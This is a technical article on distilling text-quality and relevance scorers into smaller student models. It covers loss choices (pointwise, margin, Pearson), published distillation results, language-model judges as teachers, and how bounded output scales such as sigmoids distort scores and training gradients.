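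## Distilling a scorer into a smaller model

A scorer that orders texts well and agrees with human ratings may still be too slow to use. Distillation transfers its behaviour to a smaller student model. QuantiDCE used distillation only to guard against forgetting, with a teacher and student of equal size. A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters or fewer can't reproduce everything the teacher does, so the choice of what to copy determines which properties of the teacher's scores it keeps.

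### What a student can copy

| Target | Usual loss | What the target leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | Squared error on each text (pointwise MSE) | Nothing |
| Score differences | Squared error on differences between texts for one prompt (margin MSE) | One constant per prompt |
| Relative spacing | One minus the Pearson correlation within a prompt | A constant and a positive factor per prompt |
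| Order | RankNet or margin ranking on the teacher's preferences | Any change that keeps the order |

Training the student to copy only the order of the teacher's scores makes sense when the scores themselves are crude. He and colleagues, for example, distilled word-overlap metrics, and the student learned more from the order than from the exact scores.

The student can also learn to reproduce the vectors that the teacher's hidden layers compute on the way to a score. *xCOMET-lite* (Larionov, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2024) calls this white-box distillation, and calls copying the outputs alone black-box distillation. White-box distillation extracts more information from each text, but it requires the teacher's weights and usually requires both models to be in memory at once. It also requires a way to pair the two models' layers, and in *xCOMET-lite* the teacher has 48 layers while the student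 has 12. The paper uses black-box distillation because its teacher was too large for the white-box method.

### Level, spread and shape

A short calculation shows how the first three targets are related. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's score for text $i$, $s_i$ the student's score and $r_i=s_i-t_i$ the student's error. The error on the difference between two texts is $(s_i-s_j)-(t_i-t_j)=r_i-r_j$. For a prompt with $k$ texts and an average error of $\bar r$, the squared errors on all differences add up to

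$$\sum_{i,j}(r_i-r_j)^2=2k\sum_i r_i^2-2\Bigl(\sum_i r_i\Bigr)^2=2k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Matching every pairwise difference therefore gives the same loss, up to a constant factor, as centring the errors, which means subtracting the prompt's average error from each one before squaring. *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (Dubovikov, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026; first titled *Score-Only Distillation for Compact Dense Retrieval*) uses this identity to train on 32 texts at a time without computing 1,024 pairs.

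Both forms discard $\bar r$, the error in the prompt's overall level. The pointwise loss keeps it:

$$\frac1k\sum_i r_i^2=\bar r^{\,2}+\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The last term splits again. If $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard deviations of the student's and the teacher's scores for the prompt, and $\rho$ is their Pearson correlation, then

$$\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2=(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2+2\sigma_s\sigma_t(1-\rho)$$

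Pointwise MSE is thus the sum of errors in level, spread and shape. Margin MSE over all pairs leaves out the error in level, and the Pearson loss leaves out the errors in both level and spread.

Suppose the teacher gives three texts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three students give the following scores:

| Student | Scores | Level | Spread | Shape | Pointwise MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
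| Compressed | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Misordered | 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.037 |

The pointwise loss is lowest for the compressed student and highest for the shifted one, even though the third student puts a pair in the wrong order. Margin MSE is zero for the shifted student and 0.027 after centring for the other two, although only one of them misorders a pair. The Pearson loss is at its minimum for both the shifted and compressed students.

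A student model whose scores need a fixed scale must therefore have a pointwise term in its loss. Without one, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as with the ranking losses, and no single correction could fix the scores afterwards.

A pointwise loss term trains the student to match the teacher's absolute scores, even if they aren't meaningful. If the teacher was trained with a ranking loss that compares texts only within each prompt, the offset shared by all of a prompt's scores is partly arbitrary, and a perfect student will reproduce it. Developers should check the teacher's absolute scores against human ratings before distilling, because the student's loss measures only agreement with the teacher and can't reveal this problem.

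### When the teacher's scores are nearly tied

The spread term can do harm when a prompt's candidates are too alike. Dubovikov and colleagues distilled an eight-billion-parameter embedding model into two smaller ones, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and E5-large-v2. These retrieval models turn a query and a document into separate vectors and compare them. The tests measured only how well the models ranked documents.

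Each training set had one document that people had labelled relevant and 31 others. In one version, the others were the documents that shared the most words with the query. In the second version, they were the documents that the teacher scored highest, apart from those above 95% of the relevant document's score. The second method, called hard-negative mining, is common because it gives the student difficult cases. It also leaves the teacher's scores almost equal, with a typical variance of 0.0003 within a set, compared with 0.0079 for word overlap. This table shows the change in NDCG from before training, for the Qwen student and then the E5 student:

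| Target and loss | Chosen by word overlap | Chosen by the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores, all differences | +0.018, +0.018 | +0.006, +0.023 |
| Teacher's scores, Pearson | +0.017, +0.023 | +0.030, +0.037 |
| Human label only (1 or 0), Pearson | −0.043, −0.048 | +0.034, +0.040 |

On the nearly tied sets, the difference loss mostly trained the Qwen student to shrink its scores, to about a third of their original spread. Removing only the spread term from that loss recovered about three quarters of the Pearson loss's advantage for both students.

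Dubovikov and colleagues suggest dividing the untrained student's spread by the teacher's for each prompt to see how much the ratio varies. If it's roughly constant, one learned multiplier can correct the mismatch. The ratio varied widely on the mined sets, and they recommend the Pearson loss in such cases.

That advice doesn't suit a scorer with a fixed scale, because the Pearson loss lets the student add any constant to its scores and multiply them by any positive factor, separately for each prompt. A narrow spread can also be correct for text quality. Five answers from the same good chatbot may all deserve about 0.8, and the student should learn that. It is better to add weaker texts to the set, so that the student can learn useful differences from the spread term.

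In related work on search, Jang, Hong and Moon (2026) argue in *Beyond Hard Negatives* that a student trained only on the hardest candidates misses much of the teacher's pattern of preferences, so they choose candidates from across the teacher's score range. For ranking alone, a wider range isn't always better. When Dubovikov and colleagues tried such sets with the difference loss, the Qwen student gained 0.013, twice its gain on the mined sets, but the E5 student gained only 0.009, less than half its gain on the mined sets.

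The last row of the table shows that the value of the teacher's scores depends on the candidate set. On the mined sets, the scores were no better than the human label, so the teacher helped by choosing the candidates. On the word-overlap sets, which cover a wider range of relevance, training on the label alone made both students worse than before training, while the teacher's scores improved them. Graded candidate sets resemble the word-overlap sets, which favours using the teacher's scores on them.

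### Translation metrics: more texts for the student

Researchers have distilled encoders that score machine translations into smaller encoders since at least 2021, which is close to the problem of building a small text-quality scorer. In *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) trained RemBERT, a multilingual encoder with 579 million parameters, on 479,000 human ratings with squared error, then distilled it into models with 30, 45 and 167 million parameters.

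A teacher might help by providing better labels for texts that people have already rated or by labeling new texts, and their experiment separates these two benefits. To get new texts, they altered Wikipedia sentences in 13 languages by translating them into another language and back, replacing words with a language model's guesses, and deleting words at random. The teacher then scored the resulting 80 million pairs of original and altered sentences.

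The table shows agreement with human ratings for translations from English, measured by a variant of Kendall correlation multiplied by 100. The teacher scores 52.3.

| Training of the student | 30M | 45M | 167M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 36.9 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| Teacher's scores on the same texts | 34.8 | 40.4 | 44.8 |
| Teacher's scores on those and 80 million new pairs | 39.1 | 42.6 | 47.3 |
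| The same, with five specialised students | 40.1 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

On the same texts, the teacher's labels were hardly better than the human ones, and for the smallest student they were worse. The improvement came from the new texts. Pu and colleagues report that the 167-million-parameter model keeps 92.6% of the teacher's performance, but that figure is for the last row, where five students each handle a group of related languages; a single student keeps about 90%.

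Specialisation helps because a small model has little capacity to share between languages. A quality scorer for essays, code and conversation could have the same limit, and the equivalent solution would be to train a separate student for each type of text.

The 167-million-parameter student has 29% of the teacher's parameters but ran only about 1.5 times as fast. Grouping sentences of similar length to reduce computation on padding had already made the teacher 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

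Larionov and colleagues compressed their scorer much further, distilling a teacher with 10.7 billion parameters, xCOMET-XXL, into a student with 278 million, the encoder mDeBERTa. They collected source sentences with good translations and generated alternatives with translation systems of different sizes and ages, so that the quality would vary. They also corrupted some of the good translations. The teacher scored each of the resulting 14 million examples from 0 to 1 and marked the errors in it, and the student learned to reproduce the scores and the error markings.

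The student's Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.388, compared with 0.432 for the teacher. Two older metrics with about 580 million parameters, BLEURT-20 and COMET-22, reached 0.365 and 0.361. The same student trained only on the smaller set of human annotations reached 0.298. The student's two training sets differ in both the source of the labels and the number of texts, but Pu and colleagues' results suggest that the number of texts matters more.

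By these figures, the student keeps 90% of the teacher's correlation. Larionov and colleagues report 92.1%, probably because they average this result with one from a second test, without reference translations, in which the student kept 94%. On a consumer GPU, the student scored about 15 times as many translations per second as the teacher and needed less than a tenth of the memory.

Other methods sometimes compress a scorer better than distillation does. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, cut the teacher's peak memory from 22 to 8 gigabytes at three bits per weight and left its correlation at 0.435. It also made the teacher about three times slower, so it suits a developer who is short of memory but can accept slower scoring. Removing 16 of the teacher's 48 layers and retraining a small part of the rest gave a correlation of 0.398 and about 1.5 times the speed. Not all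 of these methods combine well with distillation. Storing the distilled student's weights in four bits lowered its correlation only to 0.379, but removing layers from it lowered the correlation to about 0.26.

### Giving score differences more weight

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Distilling Large Language Models into BERT*, distilled a seven-billion-parameter decoder into a BERT encoder with six layers for a commercial search engine. Their system, DisRanker, learned from the teacher's scores for 46.8 million pairs of a query and a document. The loss adds a margin term to a pointwise one. With errors $r_1$ and $r_2$ on a relevant and an irrelevant document, it is

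$$r_1^2+r_2^2+\beta(r_1-r_2)^2,\qquad \beta=0.4$$

They compared this hybrid with each of its parts. Their main measure was the positive-negative ratio, which is usually the number of pairs in the right order divided by the number in the wrong order. The third column converts this ratio into the share of pairs in the right order.

| Loss | Positive-negative ratio | Pairs in the right order | NDCG of the top five |
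|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 3.534 | 77.9% | 0.8496 |
| Margin | 3.554 | 78.0% | 0.8460 |
| Hybrid | 3.593 | 78.2% | 0.8536 |
| Teacher | 3.643 | 78.5% | 0.8793 |

Ye, Hu and colleagues conclude that absolute scores and differences give the student distinct information. The algebra doesn't support this, because anyone who knows the absolute scores can compute the differences. The hybrid loss can be rewritten as

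$$2\bar r^{\,2}+\bigl(\tfrac12+\beta\bigr)(r_1-r_2)^2$$

The pointwise loss has the same form with $\beta=0$. Adding the margin term therefore multiplies the weight on differences by 1.8, from 0.5 to 0.9, and doesn't change the weight on the level. A student with unlimited capacity would match the teacher's scores with either loss. A small student will make some errors, and the hybrid loss shifts them from the differences to the level. That is sensible for a search engine, though it increased the share of correctly ordered pairs by only 0.3 percentage points.

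The student cut the time per batch from about 100 milliseconds to 10, and Tencent put it into service in February 2024. In a week-long test against the previous model, which was also a six-layer distilled BERT, users spent 1.2% longer on the pages they opened.

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the margin idea to reward models and adds a new way of making pairs. The student is a three-billion-parameter decoder, and the teachers are GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B. Two independent answers to a prompt usually differ in length, format and style as well as quality, so a student can learn to score length or style instead of quality. The teacher therefore explains what is wrong with the worse answer and repairs it with as few changes as possible. For example, when a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list, the worse answer recommends `L[0]` and the repaired one is identical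 except for `L[-1]`.

The teacher also grades the answers from 1 to 10, and the student learns to reproduce the difference between the two grades with squared error. A final term keeps the student able to write, by training it to predict the teacher's own answers word by word. The table gives accuracy on *RewardBench* after training on answers to 10,000 prompts:

| Training of the student | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
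|---|---|---|
| Preferences only, Bradley-Terry | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Grades, pointwise regression | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| Grades, margin regression | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| Margin regression and edited pairs | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| The same, with the writing term | 79.5% | 80.2% |

The student learned more from grades than from preferences alone. Neither way of using grades was consistently better here, although margin regression scored about 1.5 points higher than pointwise regression with both teachers on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. A developer who chose pointwise regression to keep a fixed scale would therefore have lost little performance.

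The later rows are less certain, partly because the edited pairs were added to the original ones, so the student also had more training data. Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the writing term to 0.2, which gave the best results on the same benchmarks they report. With GPT-4o as the teacher, a weight of 0.3 lowered accuracy to 76.0%, below the result without the term. The writing term suits decoders, and an encoder that only scores would need a different safeguard.

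### Distillation compared with direct training

A developer with enough human labels could skip the teacher and train the small model on the labels directly. In *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two options on the same texts. Their models are all decoders used as rerankers, which read a query and a passage together and score the passage's relevance. Direct training used a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for picking from a list the passage that people marked as relevant. For distillation, they trained a seven-billion-parameter teacher with the same loss, then trained the students to match its scores after a softmax over each list. This is ListNet's loss with the teacher's scores in place of ratings, so adding a constant to all of a student's scores for a query doesn't change the loss.

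The first two columns of figures below show scores on queries like those in training, based on how high the first relevant passage ranks. The other two show average NDCG, multiplied by 100, on 13 collections not used in training.

| Size | Familiar, direct | Familiar, distilled | Unfamiliar, direct | Unfamiliar, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 42.1 | 43.5 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.5 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
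| 3 billion | 43.9 | 44.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| 7 billion | 44.8 (the teacher) | 44.7 | 56.5 (the teacher) | 55.8 |

Distillation usually improved the smaller models by about a point. A student the same size as the teacher did not benefit, and even lost some accuracy on unfamiliar texts. When Xu and colleagues switched to a more varied training set, the advantage shrank to 0.5 points for the smallest model and 0.2 for the three-billion-parameter model. With more labelled data, direct training eventually overtook distillation on familiar kinds of text but not on unfamiliar ones.

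The design holds the texts fixed, so it leaves out the teacher's main advantage, the ability to label texts nobody has rated. The small gains agree with Pu and colleagues' result for the same condition. Human ratings of text quality are scarce and unlabelled texts are plentiful, so the case for distillation is stronger than these figures alone suggest.

### Language models as teachers

A language-model judge with no scoring head can still supply the grades for training a scorer. The best-known example is the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained on whole-number grades that Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave to 460,000 web pages. Training left its small encoder fixed and fit only a new linear head with fewer than a thousand weights.

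The developers then treated the scorer as a filter that keeps pages scoring at least 3. On held-out pages, its decisions had an F1 of 82% against the teacher's grades. F1 combines precision, the share of kept pages that the teacher also graded 3 or higher, with recall, the share of such pages that the filter kept. If precision and recall are equal, the teacher graded 18% of the kept pages below 3, and the filter discarded 18% of the pages it should have kept. That is adequate for filtering trillions of tokens, where a few borderline pages do little damage. But F1 doesn't measure whether an exact score, such as 4.2, is right, and here it measures agreement with Llama, including Llama's biases.

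Whole-number grades discard part of what the judge knows. Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible token, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. The expected score uses all of them:

$$\mu=\sum_g g\,P(g)$$

where $P(g)$ is the probability of grade $g$. Two texts can get the same grade and still have clearly different expected scores:

| | $P(3)$ | $P(4)$ | $P(5)$ | Most likely grade | Expected score |
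|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Text B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |

More training texts don't solve this problem. If the judge always returns its most likely grade, every text like A or B gets a 4. A student trained on differences would learn that the two kinds are equally good.

The loss is worst for pairs that differ only slightly, as Zhou and colleagues found with their edited answers. When Qwen3-14B graded the original and the repaired answer afresh, it often gave them the same or nearly the same grade. The student then scored 75.8% on *RewardBench*, almost the same as without the edited pairs. Zhou and colleagues then showed the teacher its earlier grade for the original and its own explanation of the repair, and had it grade the repaired answer relative to that earlier grade. The student's accuracy rose to 78.7%. However, the teacher was now grading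 its own repair, and its input showed that the change was meant as an improvement, so it may have exaggerated the difference. A developer who needs those grades on an absolute scale should compare some of them with human ratings.

Two studies from 2026 support expected scores more directly. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested small language models as judges of summaries, conversations, explanations and translations. In most usable combinations of judge and dataset, expected scores matched people's rankings of the texts better than the most likely grades did. The researchers also tried five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was the best in at least one of 30 combinations, so a finer range such as 1–100 can't reliably replace reading the probabilities. The experiments didn't train students on the judges' scores.

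In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a student to judge generated images rather than text. The teacher has 27 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it grades. The student has nine billion and learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over grades without writing out the reasoning. Both are decoders that accept images.

The student agreed with human preferences on 88.6% of pairs, close to the teacher's 89.6%. Models of the student's size scored 84.0% when trained the same way as the teacher and 83.1% when trained to imitate the teacher's reasoning. They wrote about 750 tokens per grade, while the distilled student needed one. Jin and colleagues found that, during the teacher's training, rewards based on the expected score worked better than rewards based on the written grade. They don't compare their student with one that learned only the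 teacher's expected scores or whole-number grades, so it isn't clear how much learning the full distribution helped.

A judge's distribution over grades contains information about its uncertainty that the expected score lacks. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 has the same expected score as one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5, but their distributions differ. A student encoder can learn the distribution if its head has one output per grade instead of a single number. The developer can then compute the expected score from those outputs.

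When a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, a developer can sample the judge's grade from them instead of always taking the most likely grade. Text A would then get a 3 in 30% of draws, a 4 in 60% and a 5 in 10%. Individual draws are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.6, but they average out to the expected score, and squared error trains the student towards averages. With a fixed budget, grading many texts once each is likely to be more useful than grading a few texts many times.

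When a judge writes out its reasoning before grading, that reasoning may determine the grade, so one number gets nearly all the probability. The uncertainty then comes from which reasoning the judge happened to write, and only repeated runs or many similar texts can average it out.

### The choices in order, with a current recipe

Hugging Face's *Introducing the Ettin Reranker Family* (2026) documents a complete distillation recipe with public data and code. It describes six encoders, with 17 million to one billion parameters, distilled from mxbai-rerank-large-v2, a reranker with 1.54 billion. These models score relevance rather than quality, but distilling a quality scorer involves the same sequence of decisions.

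The choice of teacher comes first because it limits how well the student can perform. Hugging Face's largest student almost exactly matches its teacher on a standard search benchmark, with an average NDCG of 0.6114 compared with 0.6115. Another public reranker reaches 0.6367, and Hugging Face expects that closing this gap would take a stronger teacher. For text quality, the best teacher is the one whose scores and rankings agree most closely with human ratings of the texts the student will score, which may not be the top model on a general leaderboard.

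The next step is to gather unlabelled texts. Hugging Face used about 143 million query-document pairs and trained on them only once, preferring more data to repeated passes. Part of the collection has up to 2,048 candidates per query, from which the recipe takes 64. Half are the relevant document and the hardest wrong ones, and the other half are documents of medium difficulty from further down the teacher's ranking. A quality scorer needs a similar mixture, which a developer can get by collecting responses from strong and weak models and adding damaged versions, as Larionov and colleagues did. The developer doesn't need to know the order of these texts in advance, because the teacher ranks them.

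The target should keep as much of the teacher's information as storage allows. Hugging Face saved the raw scores, which run from about −12 to 22, and trained on them without rescaling. Whether to copy scores before or after mapping them to a bounded scale matters mostly near the ends of the scale. With a language-model judge, it's worth saving the probability of every grade, which makes it easy to compute the expected score later. The probabilities can't be recovered from a single saved grade, such as 4.

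Hugging Face used pointwise MSE, which worked at every model size with changes only to the learning rate and batch size, but the recipe doesn't compare it with other losses. Pointwise MSE is also the right starting point for a fixed scale. If the student makes too many ordering mistakes within prompts, adding a margin term will put more weight on score differences and less on absolute scores. The best way to choose that term's weight is to test it on held-out human ratings.

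Training a student to copy its teacher's scores doesn't make those scores comparable across questions. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the 32-million-parameter student gives 10.82 to a sentence that correctly names Mars as the Red Planet and 9.86 to one that describes Saturn. For a question about where Apple was founded, it gives 2.97 to a sentence about the Fuji apple. The Saturn and Fuji sentences both fail to answer their questions, but their scores differ by almost seven points.

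Student size is chosen last, because the same labelled texts can train several sizes. The table below gives search scores averaged over six first-stage systems, which supply the candidates. Those systems average 0.493 without a reranker, and the fourth column shows how much of the teacher's improvement over that figure each student keeps. The last two columns give query-document pairs per second on an H100 GPU and on a desktop processor.

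| Parameters | NDCG | Share of the teacher's NDCG | Share of the teacher's improvement | GPU | CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.558 | 91% | 54% | 7,517 | 267 |
| 32 million | 0.578 | 95% | 72% | 6,602 | 93 |
| 68 million | 0.592 | 97% | 83% | 4,913 | 31 |
| 150 million | 0.599 | 98% | 90% | 3,237 | 14 |
| 400 million | 0.609 | 100% | 98% | 1,738 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 0.611 | 100% | 100% | 928 | 2 |

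The smallest student keeps 91% of the teacher's NDCG but only about half of the improvement the teacher provides. Most distillation papers report the first figure, the percentage of the teacher's performance, which makes this student look much better than it is. Hugging Face also chose the final version of each model by its result on this benchmark, which slightly inflates the scores of all six.

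The right student size depends on the hardware. On the GPU, the 17-million-parameter student is only 2.3 times as fast as the 150-million-parameter one, a small gain for losing more than a third of the teacher's improvement. On the desktop processor, it is 19 times as fast.

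## How a bounded scale distorts scores

The raw scores in Hugging Face's recipe run from about −12 to 22, which is fine for sorting search results. But a user who expects a quality score from 0 to 1, or a grade from 1 to 5, needs an output that stays inside that range. Every way of keeping scores within a range changes how they behave near its two ends, and some also interfere with training.

### Three ways to stay on the scale

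The simplest method keeps the linear head and clips its output, so that anything above 5 becomes 5 and anything below 1 becomes 1. Raw scores of 5.2 and 6.0 then tie. Clipping a finished score can only bring it closer to the true rating, because no rating lies outside the scale. During training, however, a small change to a raw score of 6.0 leaves the clipped score at 5, so the gradient is zero and training never corrects the score, even if the text deserves a 1. It is therefore better to clip only after training.

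Another method passes the raw score $z$ through a sigmoid and stretches the result to the range:

$$s=1+\frac{4}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The score approaches 1 and 5 but never reaches them. Raising $z$ from 3.7 to 6.0 moves the score only from 4.90 to 4.99, while the same increase from $z=0$ moves it from 3.0 to 4.6.

A head can also have one output per level, turn the outputs into probabilities with a softmax, and return the expected score. That score equals 5, the top level, only if that level gets all the probability. With 95% on 5 and 5% on 4, the score is 4.95. If the only levels are 0 and 1, this head is the same as a sigmoid applied to the difference between its two outputs, so it flattens at the ends in the same way. Its advantage is that each level can have its own training target. For a text that 70% of raters graded 4 and 30% graded 5, the targets are 0.7 and 0.3.

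### Saturation

If a teacher gives two good texts raw scores of 5 and 7, a sigmoid turns them into 0.993 and 0.999. A student that gives both texts 0.996 has a squared error of only 0.000008 on each, so training does almost nothing to teach it which is better. Raw scores of −1 and 1 are equally far apart, but they become 0.27 and 0.73. A student that gives both of those texts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.053 on each, over 6,000 times as much.

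Real teachers often produce raw scores well beyond 5. One of Hugging Face's students scored the sentence about Mars 10.82 and the sentence about Saturn 9.86, which a sigmoid would turn into 0.99998 and 0.99995. Rounding can remove even that difference. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in model training, has no value between 0.996 and 1, so it stores the sigmoid of any raw score above about 6.2 as exactly 1.

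Saturation appears as a tall, narrow spike near one end of the histogram of bounded scores, while the raw scores for the same texts are spread out.

The remedy in distillation is to train the student on the teacher's raw scores and apply the sigmoid afterwards. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained shallow networks to copy deep ones that recognised speech sounds and images. They found that matching the teacher's raw scores worked better than matching its probabilities, whether they used squared error or a measure of the distance between distributions. In their example, a teacher gives three classes raw scores of 10, 20 and 30, which become probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. A student that copies these probabilities can ignore the first two classes.

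They also point out that raw scores of −10, 0 and 10 would produce the same probabilities, so some of the teacher's information is lost. This applies to a head with one output per level, where adding a constant to every output doesn't change the probabilities. It doesn't apply to a single sigmoid, which maps each raw score to a different value but makes some differences very small.

Matching raw scores can instead overemphasize differences that barely affect the final score. A student that predicts 15 when the teacher's raw score is 22 has a squared error of 49, although both are effectively 1 on the final scale. A small student may use much of its capacity to reduce such errors. Limiting the teacher's raw scores to between −7 and 7 before training the student would avoid this and still preserve the difference between 5 and 7.

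A scorer trained from scratch can keep its raw scores out of the sigmoid's flat regions. Tan and Monz set the limits in ReMedy's penalty at 3 and −3 because a sigmoid covers about 90% of its range between them. To keep good translations from all scoring near 1, they then divided the raw scores by a temperature before applying the sigmoid, choosing the temperature that spread the scores most evenly over 20 bins. The final scores still cover little of the scale, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The raw scores had a mean of 1.93 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so nearly all were positive, and a sigmoid maps every positive number above 0.5 at any temperature. Using the lower half of the scale would also require subtracting a constant from the raw scores.

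### Weak correction of confident mistakes

A sigmoid also weakens the correction of large mistakes. If the bounded score is $p$ and the target is $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the raw score is

$$2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the sigmoid, which is nearly zero at both ends. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, avoids this problem:

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

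Its gradient is simply $p-y$, because the slope cancels out. The table compares the gradients for a text that deserves 0.

| Score | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 0.296 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.900 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.990 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 501 |

For a text that should score 0, squared error gives the strongest correction when the model scores it 0.67. A score of 0.99 is a larger error but gets only a fifteenth of that correction. Raising the learning rate doesn't help much, because it multiplies every correction by the same factor, so moderate errors still get the strongest corrections.

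The sign of this distortion is a small group of texts with scores near one end of the scale and ratings near the other. This group hardly shrinks as training continues. In a reliability plot, which shows the average rating for each range of scores, these texts lower the average in the top range to below the diagonal and raise the average in the bottom range to above it.

Cross-entropy works with graded ratings as well as labels of 0 and 1. For a target of 0.7, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.7, where it equals 0.611. Developers who are used to squared error, which would be zero there, may mistake the remaining loss for poor training.

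Cross-entropy has two limitations. Its gradient is just as strong when the label is wrong. If a rater accidentally gave an excellent text 0, cross-entropy produces a strong gradient towards that 0, while squared error through a sigmoid produces only a weak one. Cross-entropy also does little to prevent saturation. Giving the texts with raw scores of 5 and 7 the same score raises the loss only about 0.0012 per text above its minimum, though this is more than under squared error. A linear head with squared error and no clipping avoids both weak gradients and saturation during training, so it's a good default when the labels are noisy.

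### The cap on preference strength

The Bradley-Terry model works from the difference between two scores, and, as Lambert notes, reward modelling usually leaves those scores unbounded. If the scores must lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 1, and the highest possible probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}=0.731$$

If scores can differ by at most 1, the model's confidence can't exceed 73%, even when every judge prefers a brilliant essay to gibberish, and the loss for such a pair can't fall below 0.313. A scale from 1 to 5 allows a difference of 4, which raises the maximum confidence to 98% for texts at opposite ends, but the limit for neighbouring whole grades is still 73%. Adding a margin to the formula makes the problem worse. In a worked example from Wang and colleagues' study of preference strength in HelpSteer2, a lead of 1 with a required margin of 3 gives a loss of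 2.13.

The cap distorts scores as well as probabilities. Suppose judges agree completely on the order of five texts, and a scorer minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over all ten pairs with scores confined to 0 to 1. The loss is lowest when the scores are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the top two texts tie and so do the bottom two. The second-best text wins three comparisons and loses one. On such a short scale, each comparison has a similar effect on a text's score, so the three wins outweigh the loss and raise the score to 1.

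When a bounded scale distorts scores, a histogram shows most texts clustered at the two ends of the scale. The training loss also levels off above 0.313. Grouping pairs by predicted probability shows the cap on predictions most directly, because no group is above 73% even though judges agree almost unanimously on many pairs.

The easiest remedy is to apply the ranking loss to the raw scores and use the bounded scores only for the loss on ratings. Another is to divide the differences by a temperature $\tau$:

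$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\tau}}$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the best scores for the five texts become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered the cap in *The Missing Coefficients*, where they estimate from people's choices how much weight each person gives to different qualities of a text. They rescale the differences in quality to between −1 and 1, which would limit the probabilities to between 27% and 73%, so they also estimate a temperature from the choices. They require the weights to sum to 1 because otherwise multiplying all the weights and the temperature by the same number would leave every probability unchanged.

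A scorer that learns its own temperature has the same ambiguity. Scores from 0.45 to 0.55 with $\tau=0.01$ fit the judges' choices exactly as well as scores from 0 to 1 with $\tau=0.1$, so removing the cap this way can produce badly compressed scores. It is safer to fix the temperature from the ratings. If texts rated 0.8 beat texts rated 0.6 in 90% of comparisons, then

$$\tau=\frac{0.8-0.6}{\log(0.9/0.1)}=0.09$$

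Face recognition ran into the same problem because its networks compare faces by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey, reports that without rescaling, the training loss stays very high. Even a network that separated 1,000 people as far as possible would give the right person a probability of only about 0.3%. *CosFace* (2018) derives a minimum scale factor by which to multiply the similarities, and says that training may not converge if the factor is too small. For 1,000 people and a target probability of 90%, the minimum is about 9.

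Losses on whole lists can have the same cap. *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025) describes rescaling a teacher's scores to between 0 and 1, clipping the highest and lowest 1%, and then dividing by a temperature of 0.3 before the softmax. If one of 20 passages scores 1 and the rest score 0, the best passage gets 60% of the total at that temperature, compared with 13% at a temperature of 1. ListNet trained on ratings from 0 to 1 can reach its optimum without a temperature, because the ratings go through the same softmax as the scores and the target shares are therefore just as even.

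A head with one output per level can also avoid the cap, in a different way. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats each response's quality as a probability distribution and defines the preference probability as the chance that the better response's score exceeds the worse one's. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. If a scorer puts all its probability on level 4 for one text and on level 3 for another, the preference probability is 100%, although the average scores differ by only one level.

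### Errors that go only one way

When a text deserves 5 out of 5, a bounded scorer can only be right or too low. Suppose a scorer's errors are symmetrical, with a standard deviation of 0.5, before its scores are clipped to the range from 1 to 5. After clipping, texts that deserve 5 get 4.80 on average and texts that deserve 1 get 1.20, while texts in the middle of the scale still get the right score on average. A chatbot that wrote only perfect answers would therefore average 4.80.

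When average scores are plotted against true ratings, this distortion appears as a line that is too flat, with scores too low at the top and too high at the bottom. Shrinkage under least squares produces the same pattern, so you can't identify the cause from this plot alone. A reliability plot, which groups texts by score, is more useful because a scorer that predicts the average rating correctly stays on the diagonal, however uncertain it is. The clipped scorer in the example leaves the diagonal. If true ratings are spread evenly over the scale, the texts it scores exactly 5 have an average true rating of only 4.69.

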